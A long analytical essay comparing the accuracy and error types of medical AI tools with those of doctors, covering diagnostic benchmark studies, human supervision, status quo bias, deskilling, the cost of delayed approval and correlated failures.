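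The model's advantage on the most dangerous diseases was less clear. For 18 teaching cases, the team had a list of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. An early version of the model, o1-preview, included a median of 92% of these diagnoses after the first assessment. This was not significantly more than senior or junior doctors included.

Microsoft's researchers restricted the doctors in their study more heavily. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive exercise. The participant starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file answers the questions. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play five roles on a virtual panel of doctors, including one who challenges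 the leading diagnosis and one who vetoes wasteful tests.

The system reached the right diagnosis in 79.9% of cases when set up to limit costs, with tests and visits costing about $2,400 a case. Its most accurate version scored 85.5% at about $7,200 a case. The 21 doctors averaged 19.9% at about $3,000, and the best scored 41%. The doctors worked on only the 56 newest cases, but this doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on those cases than on the full set.

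All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources of medical information, because the doctors could have found the published cases online and because search engines now show AI-generated summaries, which would have made it harder to separate human performance from AI performance. Those are good reasons in an experiment that tests what doctors know from memory, but in ordinary practice doctors look things up, ask colleagues and refer patients to specialists, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. The 19.9% is therefore the score of generalists working without their normal help on cases that the journal chose because they were hard.

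Researchers would not need the ban if they used unpublished cases. Brodeur and colleagues based one of their experiments on six cases that had been kept private so the answers wouldn't get out. Doctors using their usual reference sources had scored a median of 74% on them. That score can't be used to work out how much the ban lowered the Microsoft result, because the cases and marking schemes were different. But it does show that researchers can let doctors look things up without giving away the answers.

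Nori and colleagues ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. For a patient with a mysterious illness in a large hospital, I think the right comparison is the team that patient would get, but nobody tested one. In a remote clinic, a lone generalist is a much fairer comparison, although that generalist would see mostly common illnesses. The exercise included no patients who were healthy or had only minor problems, so it can't show how often the system would find disease that wasn't there. In *AI vs doctors*, a BMJ commentary, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) call the contest between AI and doctors "the wrong question for healthcare's future".

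### Doctors who use AI

Many doctors already consult AI, so a comparison with doctors who don't will soon be out of date. Brodeur and colleagues also compared o1-preview's results with those from earlier experiments, in which doctors had worked with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The task was to decide what to do next for a patient in one set of five cases, and to give a diagnosis in the six private cases. The scores are medians.

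| | Managing the patient | Diagnosing the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 34% | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| o1-preview alone | 89% | 97% |

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, commenting for the Science Media Centre, suggests that the doctors managing patients may have deferred to GPT-4, since they scored 41% and it scored 42%. But similar averages can't show whether doctors copied the model, because the two may have been right and wrong about different things. Deference is also hard to square with the diagnostic cases, where doctors with GPT-4 scored only 76% although the model alone scored 92%, so they seem to have ignored a good deal of correct advice.

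These scores are weaker evidence about the newer model. On the diagnostic cases, o1-preview's estimated lead over doctors with usual resources was 20 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41. The lead on the management cases was large and statistically clear, but a letter responding to the paper, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, disputes that the gap between the doctors' 34% and the model's 89% reflects superiority over physicians. One possible problem is that awarding points for each correct item favours whoever writes the longest sensible list.

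Wu and colleagues ran a more direct test on the NOHARM cases. They had 101 US generalist physicians each write management plans for six cases. For two cases, the physicians could use the internet and reference works but no AI; for two, they had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4; and for two, they could use anything they liked. The order of these conditions varied between physicians so that practice or fatigue would not favour one condition.

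The team scored each plan on precision, the share of its recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall, the share of the experts' recommended actions that it included. They combined the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A plan with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 score of 64%, below the simple average of 70%, because a low result on either measure lowers F1 more than it lowers the average. Severe errors counted 24 times as much as mild ones.

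Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than leading models alone. Some never used the AI, and those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. The chat records show that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out. If the physicians had added all its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or the advice GPT-5.4 gave them.

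So the physicians knew useful things that the model missed, and the way they worked with it in the trial left much of its knowledge unused. The scoring may exaggerate this somewhat. The automated marker often counted an action as missing when a plan only implied it, and many omissions concerned patient advice or follow-up, which a busy doctor may not bother to write down. The models had the same instructions and the same marker, but they had no such reason to leave things out.

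### Whether AI does better alone

Emanuel and Khosla draw a much stronger conclusion in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose practice.

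Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out evidence for the further claim that adding a doctor to a better-performing AI makes results worse. A 2024 analysis pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results where people had been better than the AI, but where the AI had been better, adding a person made results significantly worse than the AI's alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

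A doctor who checks an AI system's decisions can do harm. Suppose the doctor overrules the system in ten yes-or-no decisions and is right in four. The doctor has corrected four errors and introduced six, so patients would have been better off without the check. Doctors may be especially prone to overruling correct advice. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust advice from algorithms even after learning that it is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

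The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Emanuel and Khosla make. A finding that teams do no better than AI alone is a reason to doubt the value of supervision, but it doesn't show that supervision makes care worse. The 106 experiments do suggest that it does, but they covered only the forms of teamwork that researchers happened to test. The NOHARM trial gives some support to both sides, since its physicians did worse than AI working alone but had knowledge that could have improved on it. Better training or software might achieve some of that improvement, for example by making a doctor give a reason before dropping one of the tool's suggestions.

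Emanuel and Khosla also compare medicine with chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and programs. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical model may have only what someone has typed into the record. Emanuel and Khosla concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, including with unusual cases. Two of the essay's four authors have money at stake, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Those interests are a reason to check how the studies were chosen, but not evidence that the studies are wrong.

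Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco who also worked on NOHARM, replied in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that the studies mostly measure processes, such as ordering the right test, when they should measure outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. He argues that decades of attempts to improve hospital care have shown that better scores on processes don't reliably bring better outcomes. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an AI system that advised clinicians improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on the main outcome, treatment failure.

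Ranji is right that the case for AI alone needs trials that measure patient outcomes. The Kenyan trial is less damaging to Emanuel and Khosla than it first appears, because it tested clinicians who had AI advice, an arrangement they predict will disappoint. They can also cite a 2023 randomised trial in which a voice-based AI adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Those patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. This is one of the few comparisons that used real patients and their usual care. But reaching the right dose sooner is an intermediate result, and a trial would need to be larger or longer to show fewer complications of diabetes.

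### The rule that a human must supervise

Whether a supervising doctor makes an AI tool safer depends on the task, though the American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making" and many committees would treat supervision as the obvious safeguard. In the invented triage example, a clinician using the tool misses 6 serious cases and the tool alone misses 8, so requiring a clinician saves 2 people in every 100. If clinicians instead overruled more good advice than bad, they might miss 10 cases with the tool, and the same requirement would harm 2 people in every 100.

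The rule can also do harm by limiting how many people get help. Suppose there are only enough clinicians to supervise the tool for 80 of the 100 people with serious conditions, and the other 20 get no care. There would be 4.8 misses among the supervised patients and 12 among the others, for a total of 16.8, compared with 8 if everyone used the tool unsupervised. With these figures, supervision leads to more misses overall once it leaves more than about 4% of the patients without care. Kohane's question about the alternative therefore applies to safeguards as well as tools.

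Accuracy isn't the only reason to have a doctor supervise an AI tool. A doctor can examine the patient and notice something missing from the record. Somebody also has to answer for mistakes, and epocrates, a medical reference service, notes in its summary of Emanuel and Khosla's essay that payment, regulation and liability all assume a human in that role. But a doctor can be responsible for a system without approving each of its decisions. Wu and colleagues think case-by-case review can't keep up with the volume, so they expect health systems to move towards auditing, in which clinicians oversee the AI and check its work without reviewing every output. An audit that finds an error a week later may be good enough for a reminder about a blood test, but it would be too late for a drug whose first dose could kill.

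Software can do some of the checking. When Wu and colleagues had one model review another's recommendations, errors often fell, provided that a strong model did the final review. The combined score averaged 2.6 percentage points higher when models from different companies reviewed each other's work than when a single model reviewed its own, probably because models from different companies made different mistakes. These checks have so far used written cases, and two models can still miss the same error.

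For now, a committee has good reason to keep a clinician's approval as the default for consequential decisions, because most of the evidence that AI does better alone comes from written cases and simulated patients. But it should not assume that this approval makes care safer. It could ask the manufacturer to test the tool both alone and with the clinicians who would supervise it, and to record every decision the clinicians overrule and what happened to the patient afterwards.

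## Whether familiar risks deserve more tolerance than new ones

A committee may accept that an AI tool misses fewer cases than the doctors who do the job now and still hesitate to approve it, because the doctors' mistakes are familiar and the tool's are new.

1. Current medical care is imperfect but tolerable.
2. AI tools are not comparable to current care.
3. Therefore AI tools must meet a stricter bar.

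How much the first premise supports the conclusion depends on what "tolerable" means, even though the premise sounds obvious. The second premise depends mostly on whether machines make different kinds of mistakes from people, which is a separate question. The conclusion also needs an assumption that people rarely state, which is that anything without medicine's existing claim to tolerance must be safer than medicine to be tolerated.

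### Three meanings of "tolerable"

Harm from medical care can be tolerable because it is morally acceptable. If a patient agrees to an operation after learning its risks and then suffers a known complication, nobody has wronged that patient. Harm can also be tolerable because it is unavoidable for now, when nobody knows how to reduce it at a cost the health service can afford. Or people may merely endure it because they don't notice it or can't do anything about it. For example, hospitals that fail to record about half of the harm their patients suffer can hardly claim to have judged that harm acceptable.

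Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial risk, had to define "tolerable" after a public inquiry into a nuclear power station. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), an acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take "pretty well as it is". A tolerable risk is one they live with to secure some benefit, provided someone controls it properly and reduces it further when possible. HSE refuses outright any risks that are too great, and asks for no more precautions against those that are small enough. Risks in between must be as low as reasonably practicable, given the cost of reducing them further.

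Preventable hospital deaths belong in that middle group at best. Rodwin's estimate of about 22,000 a year is roughly one for every 1,600 US hospital stays, or one for every 5,000 counting only patients who had been expected to live more than three months. The risk of death by lightning, which HSE calls negligible, is 1 in 10 million a year. Hospitals also do a lot of good, so the comparison doesn't show that they are too dangerous. But under HSE's definition, their errors are tolerable only while hospitals keep trying to reduce them.

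None of the three meanings gives much support to a stricter standard for AI. If a rate of harm is morally acceptable because patients gain far more than they lose, the same rate should be acceptable from a tool that brings the same gains, unless the tool differs in some other way that matters. If people merely endure the harm, that doesn't justify anything. Harm that is unavoidable for now becomes avoidable once a better alternative exists. Suppose doctors miss 12 of every 100 serious cases, and a tool that the hospital can afford misses 8. Four of the 12 misses are now avoidable, and the hospital can no longer excuse them by saying that diagnosis is difficult.

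A familiar harm can be excused as unavoidable until an alternative is available in practice. The legal scholar Amelie Berz argues that better statistics alone don't oblige a doctor to use an AI system. In her view, doctors have that duty only when an institution has endorsed the system and they know enough about it to judge when to rely on it. This protects the individual doctor, but it gives the institution no reason to withhold its endorsement. A committee also can't excuse the old harm as unavoidable if it refuses to let anyone test an alternative.

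### If error disqualifies AI, it disqualifies doctors

Rowe argues that consistency requires holding AI and doctors to the same standard. If the possibility of error were enough to rule out AI health advice, it would also rule out doctors, who make errors too. Hardly anyone thinks it rules out doctors, so it can't be enough to rule out AI.

The logic is sound, but it defeats only a crude objection. A committee can trust doctors and still object to how often the tool errs, or to how little anyone knows about its error rate. Rowe puts diagnostic error in primary care at 10–15% without giving a source, while a widely cited estimate for US outpatients is about 5%. A tool that erred in 8% of the same consultations would be better than doctors if Rowe's figure is right, but worse if the other is. To be consistent, the committee must apply the same tolerance for error to doctors and tools, but being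 consistent doesn't establish that a particular tool falls within that tolerance.

Rowe also points out that 70% of the digital technologies in Britain's National Health Service have no documented safety assurance, yet this causes no comparable alarm. This looks like a double standard, though the health service could remove it by testing its older software properly.

Rowe is less convincing on people who skip the doctor. One in five people who used AI for health advice decided against seeing a professional because of what the chatbot told them. Rowe takes this as a reason to improve the advice, since warnings won't stop people from seeking it. But some of those people may have needed a doctor, and others may have avoided a pointless visit. The figure supports neither side until someone finds out how many there were of each.

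### The reversal test

Status quo bias, an irrational preference for an arrangement because it is the current one, could explain why people accept errors from doctors that they would not accept from software. Psychologists have found the bias in many settings. In one study, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, about 60% wanted to keep it, and only 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58% wanted to keep it, and only 6% preferred the more reliable service.

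The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite this study and propose a way to detect the bias. The test asks people who think that changing some quantity in one direction would make things worse whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be worse. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level is better than those on either side, since it would be a coincidence if the present level happened to be the best one. The main example is human intelligence, where people who oppose a safe way of raising it rarely want to lower it.

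To apply the test to a diagnostic tool, a committee needs a quantity that can rise or fall, such as the number of missed cases. If the tool would reduce misses from 12 per 100 to 8, the opposite change would raise them to 16. Nobody thinks 12 is ideal, so an opponent of the tool must be objecting to something else, such as the cost of the change or the reliability of the estimate of 8.

The reversal test doesn't work for every quantity. In a hospital without AI, the share of diagnoses that AI makes is already zero and can't go lower. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose.

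A looser version swaps doctors and software. In an imagined country, software has made these diagnoses for 20 years and misses 8 cases in 100, and a reformer proposes giving the work to doctors, who miss 12. Almost any committee would refuse. If the same committee would also refuse to replace doctors with the software in the real world, it seems to favour whichever is already in use.

That conclusion is premature, because the imaginary committee has 20 years of records on the software, while a real one may have a single trial. For a fair comparison, suppose a fire has destroyed the records and the imaginary committee has only the evidence a real one would have today. If it would now switch to doctors, its preference for them rests on a judgement about the evidence. If it would still keep the software, a real committee needs some other reason to reject the same software.

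### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord also offer a more elaborate test, in which a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence and people take a safe gene therapy that restores it. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone prevents it. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been worth taking even without the poison.

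The medical equivalent might be a hospital that misses 12 cases in 100, loses several experienced doctors and starts to miss 16. It adopts an AI tool, which brings the number back to 12. Three years later it has filled the vacancies and, with the tool still running, expects to miss only 8. Hardly anyone would switch the tool off to return to 12. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, this is a strong reason to introduce the tool without waiting for a staff shortage.

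They say the answer already accounts for risk and the costs of change. For a medical tool, that is only partly true. By the third year the hospital has paid for the training and seen how the tool performs, while a hospital deciding today has done neither. So the test shows that the committee has no good reason to prefer 12 misses to 8, but the committee can still doubt that the tool will achieve 8 and ask how much harm the changeover might do.

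### Known and unknown risks

Most people would rather face a danger they understand. The UK's Health and Safety Executive notes that people seem more willing to tolerate electrocution at home, which killed 40 people a year at the time, than a more insidious hazard such as poisoning. A public body should take such feelings into account, but they don't show that the unfamiliar danger is greater.

Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty alone is no reason to leave things as they are, since results can turn out better than expected as well as worse. Suppose a committee thinks a tool is equally likely to cut misses by 30% or to increase them by 10%. The average is a 10% cut, which would be enough for approval if the committee looked only at the average. But the committee can also try the tool on a small scale first. If the tool proves worse, few patients suffer, and if it proves better, the remaining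 patients get the benefit a little later. Uncertainty therefore justifies requiring more evidence before wide use, but not a lower error rate. The extra requirement should shrink as experience makes the tool's risks familiar too.

People can be familiar with a risk without knowing how large it is. For many tasks, nobody has measured how often clinicians err, so a committee may have better error figures for a new tool than for doctors it has worked with for years.

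In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen argues more broadly that an inclination to keep things as they are probably has some lasting adaptive value, even when people can't give reasons for it. This is most plausible where people quickly see the results of their choices. A doctor who misses a cancer may never hear about it, so the fact that doctors have long diagnosed cancer in a certain way is weak evidence that the method works well.

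### Doing harm and allowing it

A hospital that introduces a tool that injures patients has harmed them, but if it waits and patients suffer from existing errors, it may seem only to have allowed the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. Bostrom and Ord's tests can't settle this disagreement because they cover only consequences.

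Even if doing harm is worse than allowing it, AI and doctors rarely differ in which they do. Either can allow harm by missing a diagnosis or do harm by writing a wrong prescription. A hospital does more than allow its doctors' mistakes, because it employs the doctors and sends patients to them. A regulator's role is more like allowing harm, but that is true for both AI and doctors, because approving a tool only allows other people to use it.

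The distinction between familiar and new risks matters more when a change takes something away from people. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, describes two drowning strangers whom you could save only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Many people would refuse, even though taking the lifebuoy would save one more life, partly because of a special duty to their mother and partly because doing so would kill her. A hospital would face a similar objection if it withdrew specialists from some patients to pay for an AI tool for patients who have none, even if fewer diagnoses were missed overall.

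The difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it also matters for patients who now get no treatment. Only their illness harms them now, but a prescribing tool might injure some of them with a drug. Suppose that for every 100 such patients, the tool saves 5 from serious harm and injures 3. A committee that counts these equally would approve the tool, but one that considers causing an injury twice as bad as failing to prevent one would reject it. That committee would count the 3 injuries as 6, so it would approve the tool only if it saved more than 6 patients. The safety standard could therefore be much stricter in these cases, but philosophers don't agree on how much extra weight to give the injuries a tool causes. The weight should probably be lower when patients understand the risk and choose to take it.

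### Transition costs and lost skills

When a hospital adopts a new tool, it has to train staff and change its routines, and people may make more mistakes while they get used to it. Bostrom and Ord accept that this kind of disruption can be a good reason to keep things as they are when the benefits are small. Their example is making everyone four inches taller, which would do little good and leave clothes, buildings and vehicles the wrong size. For larger improvements, they argue that a permanent benefit can outweigh a temporary disruption.

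The benefits of software are often less permanent, because hospitals replace their software. Suppose switching to an AI tool harms 30 patients, and the tool then spares 20 a year. Offsetting the harm of the switch takes 18 months, so if the hospital moves to another product after a year, patients will have been worse off overall. A committee can reasonably require a tool to prevent enough harm each year, compared with current care, to offset the switch within the time the hospital expects to use it. If the hospital expects to use this tool for five years, the tool must spare at least 30 divided by 5, or 6, patients a year.

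The loss of skills is more worrying, because a hospital may not be able to reverse it. Doctors who stop making a diagnosis themselves may forget how, and then nobody could take over if the tool failed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats the drop as a warning sign, not proof, because something else may have changed between the two periods.

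Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after the doctors' use of an AI system that detects polyps. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% afterwards. Among the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but mostly because the three who had found polyps least often did few examinations in the last phase. The rise almost disappeared once the team adjusted for differences between doctors.

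These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes falls of up to about five percentage points, close to the six-point fall in the other study, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Each doctor also used the AI for only 69 to 312 examinations, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of relying on it for ten years.

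Even a real six-point loss might not justify a much higher bar for accuracy. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 points. If a hospital gained that much whenever the system was running and lost 6 points whenever it wasn't, it would be worse off overall only if the system was down more than about 70% of the time. This assumes that doctors who lose skill still do just as well with the AI's help, which may be false.

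The gain may also be smaller in ordinary practice. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it, and where a tool brings no gain, any loss of skill makes patients worse off. A hospital can guard against this loss by having doctors do some examinations without the tool and checking how well they perform.

### Consent to familiar institutions

People have grown up with doctors and broadly accept them, but they haven't yet had much chance to accept medical AI. HSE observes that people want the risks others impose on them to be far lower than the risks they choose. It also holds that the public should decide whether to run major risks, through open discussion and elected institutions, because experts have no right to decide alone for the people who bear those risks. A hospital that uses an AI tool to read every patient's scan without telling anyone imposes a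 risk the patients didn't choose, and they could fairly demand a strict safety standard.

Most patients consent to current care only loosely. They agree to see a doctor, usually without knowing how often doctors miss the condition they may have, and they rarely choose who reads their scan. Someone who consults a chatbot because the wait for a doctor is too long has chosen more deliberately, though perhaps with no better idea of the risk. Consent is therefore a good reason to tell patients about a tool and to offer them a clinician where one is available. Once patients have that choice, consent is a much weaker reason to demand fewer errors from the tool than from the clinician.

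Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports that the public reacts less negatively to AI's mistakes when physicians appear actively involved in its use. This may be a good reason for a hospital to keep clinicians visibly involved when it introduces a tool, but a milder public reaction doesn't mean that the tool causes fewer injuries.

A familiar arrangement may also have some value in itself. Nebel draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have some reason to keep a valuable thing they already have, even if they could replace it with something as good or better. This plausibly applies to a patient's long relationship with a family doctor. Nebel accepts that the principle doesn't support preserving harm, so it gives no reason to tolerate missed cancers. A committee could use the principle to favour the doctor when doctor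 and tool are equally good, or to keep the doctor in the consulting room, but not to reject software that reads the patient's scans more accurately.

### The cost of a year's delay

A committee that delays a tool because it is unsure whether the tool is safe harms patients if the tool would have been better than current care. According to a 2025 article in InSight+, an Australian medical news site, doctors will increasingly have to weigh the risks of not using AI alongside the risks of using it badly. *The Risk of Standing Still*, by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, similarly argues that governments should compare the risk of deployment with the harm that health systems do every day.

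Suppose doctors assess 100,000 patients a year for some condition, and errors seriously harm 1,000 of them. A tool that is 10% safer would harm 900, and one that is 10% worse would harm 1,100. The table gives the number of patients harmed in the first year.

| Decision | Tool is 10% safer | Tool is 10% worse |
|---|---|---|
| Use it for everyone now | 900 | 1,100 |
| Wait a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
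| Try it on a tenth of patients | 990 | 1,010 |

Delaying approval by a year means 100 more patients harmed if the tool is safer and 100 fewer if it is worse. If those were the only two possibilities and the committee cared only about that year, it should approve the tool whenever it thought the tool was more likely to be safer. But the wrong decision either way would harm 1,000 extra patients over ten years, so it is worth finding out whether the tool is safer. The committee can find out by running the small trial, but it would learn nothing by waiting unless someone else were testing the tool.

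For a common disease, the numbers are much larger. Newman-Toker estimates that about 94,000 US stroke patients a year suffer serious harm after a missed or late diagnosis. If every hospital used a tool that was 10% safer, there would be about 9,400 fewer such patients a year, or about 9,400 more if the tool was 10% worse. The true differences would be smaller, because some of these patients would have been harmed even with a prompt diagnosis.

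Suppose a tenth of hospitals start using the tool each year, so that all have it by the tenth year. If the tool is safer, starting a year late would still result in about 9,400 more patients being harmed by the end of the decade, because every later stage of adoption would also be a year late. If the tool is worse and monitoring reveals this after one year, only a tenth of hospitals will have used it, and it will have harmed about 940 extra patients. If nobody notices for three years, the number rises to about 5,600. The case for an early start therefore depends heavily on how quickly hospitals would recognise a bad tool, and they have a poor record of logging harm.

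A similar calculation for self-driving cars suggests that an early start would save more lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve over time and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators make manufacturers wait until 2040, when the cars are almost perfect, and they save 580,000. An early start saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined.

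Both scenarios assume that the cars are safer when they go on sale, whereas a medical committee has to find out whether a tool is safer. The researchers also expect the cars to improve faster the more they drive. Diagnostic software will improve with use only if hospitals record what happened to patients and the manufacturer uses those records. Kalra, whose husband ran a self-driving vehicle company, says the right moment for release is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". She doesn't recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver, because a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry.

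### Who has to prove what

Rowe says that the burden of proof "runs both ways", and the delay calculation supports this. A committee should not presume that current care is safer just because it is already in place. The manufacturer has the software and profits from selling it, so it should have to show how well the tool performs. The hospital should have to do the same for its clinicians, since it has the records of current care. Without both sets of figures, a committee can't tell whether waiting is the cautious choice. If it decides to wait, it should say which result would change its mind, who will obtain it and by when.

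## Whether AI errors differ in kind from human errors

A hospital may have reliable error rates for both an AI tool and its clinicians and still doubt that the two can be compared. Ten errors by software might be worse than ten by doctors if nobody could foresee them, if they all came from one fault, or if nobody would be held responsible for them. Such a difference justifies a lower permitted error rate only if fewer errors would solve the problem. Monitoring, compensation or limits on use may solve it better.

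### Strange errors

A strange error is a kind of machine mistake that no competent human would make. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) define it as a wildly wrong answer whose trigger people either can't see or would think irrelevant. In the best-known example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked almost the same, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% probability. Classifiers also make such errors on unaltered photographs.

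Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who thinks a patient is eligible for chemotherapy and an AI system that reaches the opposite conclusion from the same data. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 judgements and the AI in 990. They argue that the AI's better score doesn't settle whom to believe, because the scores show only how often each is wrong, not what kinds of mistakes each makes. This matters little with a human expert, since other people make similar mistakes and know roughly what to expect, but people lack that background knowledge about software. Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger recognises pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Anyone who learned this would wonder whether Roger knows what a cube is, even though his score would be unchanged.

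The argument shows that a score leaves something out, but not that the oncologist deserves as much belief as the AI. Over 1,000 patients, the AI makes 10 errors and the oncologist makes 50. Eligibility for chemotherapy is a yes-or-no question, so whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they never err on the same patient, they disagree about 60 patients, and the AI is right about 50 of them, or 83%. Any overlap in their errors raises that share. For example, if both are wrong about the same 5 patients, they disagree about 50, and the AI is right about 45 of them, or 90%. Someone who knows only the two scores should therefore believe the AI when they disagree. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also concede that a yes-or-no judgement may not leave room for a wildly wrong answer, which makes chemotherapy eligibility an awkward example for them.

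Extra information can still be a reason to trust the oncologist over the AI. If the AI relied on a blood result that the oncologist knows belongs to another patient, their overall scores no longer matter. The kind of error also matters when some errors do more harm than others. The AI's 10 errors would do more harm in total than the oncologist's 50 if they were, on average, more than five times as harmful. Such a difference is most likely where software chooses among many possible answers, such as hundreds of diagnoses or a range of doses. A committee can account for this by weighting each error by its harm, as the NOHARM study did.

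It is also unclear how strange the errors of current medical AI are, since Rathkopf and Heinrichs drew their examples from image classifiers. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), reviewers examined the written reasoning of 17 language models in 1,008 evaluations and found errors in 8.8%. The most common were familiar human ones: ending the search for information too soon, settling on a diagnosis before checking it properly, and fixating on a first impression. Invented information was rare. But the reviewers used a list of error types developed for doctors, which made them more likely to find the errors doctors make.

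Other evidence points to less human failings. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites studies in which language models became more or less accurate when researchers reordered the same clinical facts, or gave inconsistent answers to identical questions. Few doctors would expect the order of the facts to matter so much, so the order effect fits the part of the definition about irrelevant triggers. According to *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of research on cancer that spreads along nerves, pathology software can mistake smooth muscle for nerve and may repeat the mistake in similar cases. Once someone has described this error, it is no longer alien to pathologists, and hospitals can test for it.

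A doctor who is unsure can ask a colleague, and an AI tool's answers could be checked in the same way if the tool were less confident when it was wrong. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. When the models answered from memory, confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that could have led to serious harm. A hospital can't rely on such a small gap to pick out the dangerous answers. Doctors can be overconfident too, but the study did not test any, so it doesn't show whether they are better at recognising their own mistakes.

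One possible remedy is to ban tools whose errors are too strange. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a rule under which experts would decide how far apart different answers are, and no output could be further than a set distance from the correct answer. They object that no amount of testing can prove a tool will never exceed the limit, and that the rule could exclude an accurate tool in favour of one that makes more errors of a familiar kind. The first objection is serious for rare errors. If a tool makes no strange errors in 3,000 test cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 strange errors among a million patients.

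Testing whether trivial changes to the input alter the output would be more useful than demanding a better overall score, and so would adding an automatic check that stops implausible results, such as a dose ten times the usual one. A better score wouldn't help much, because a tool could improve on ordinary cases and still occasionally give an absurd answer. If no such check is possible and a single absurd answer could kill a patient, a committee has good reason to limit the tool to giving advice.

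### When one fault affects everyone

Suppose doctors make a million decisions a year, each with a 1% chance of error, and one doctor's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Now suppose a single tool makes all those decisions instead, with a 1% chance each year of getting every one wrong and a 99% chance of getting every one right.

| | Average errors a year | Usual result | Worst plausible year |
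|---|---|---|---|
| Independent doctors | 10,000 | 9,700 to 10,300 | Slightly more than 10,300 |
| One tool | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a million patients are treated in a year. If doctors make independent errors that harm 1% of them, there are about 10,000 victims over the year. If the patients all rely on one AI tool with a 1% chance of a fault that harms everyone, each patient's risk and the average number harmed are the same, but a million people could be harmed at once. A health service that can treat 10,000 victims over a year might be unable to treat a million together, and there might be nobody able to compensate them.

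A stricter error rate does little to limit the worst case. If the committee required the chance of failure to be 0.5%, the average would fall to 5,000 errors a year, but the worst year would still bring a million. Letting the tool make only a tenth of the decisions would cut the worst case to 100,000. Fast detection would cut it further. If staff noticed a total failure and stopped the tool after 1% of the year, or just under four days, the worst case would be 10,000 errors and the average 100. A fault that affected only people taking a particular drug would be harder to notice than a total failure, and could last for years.

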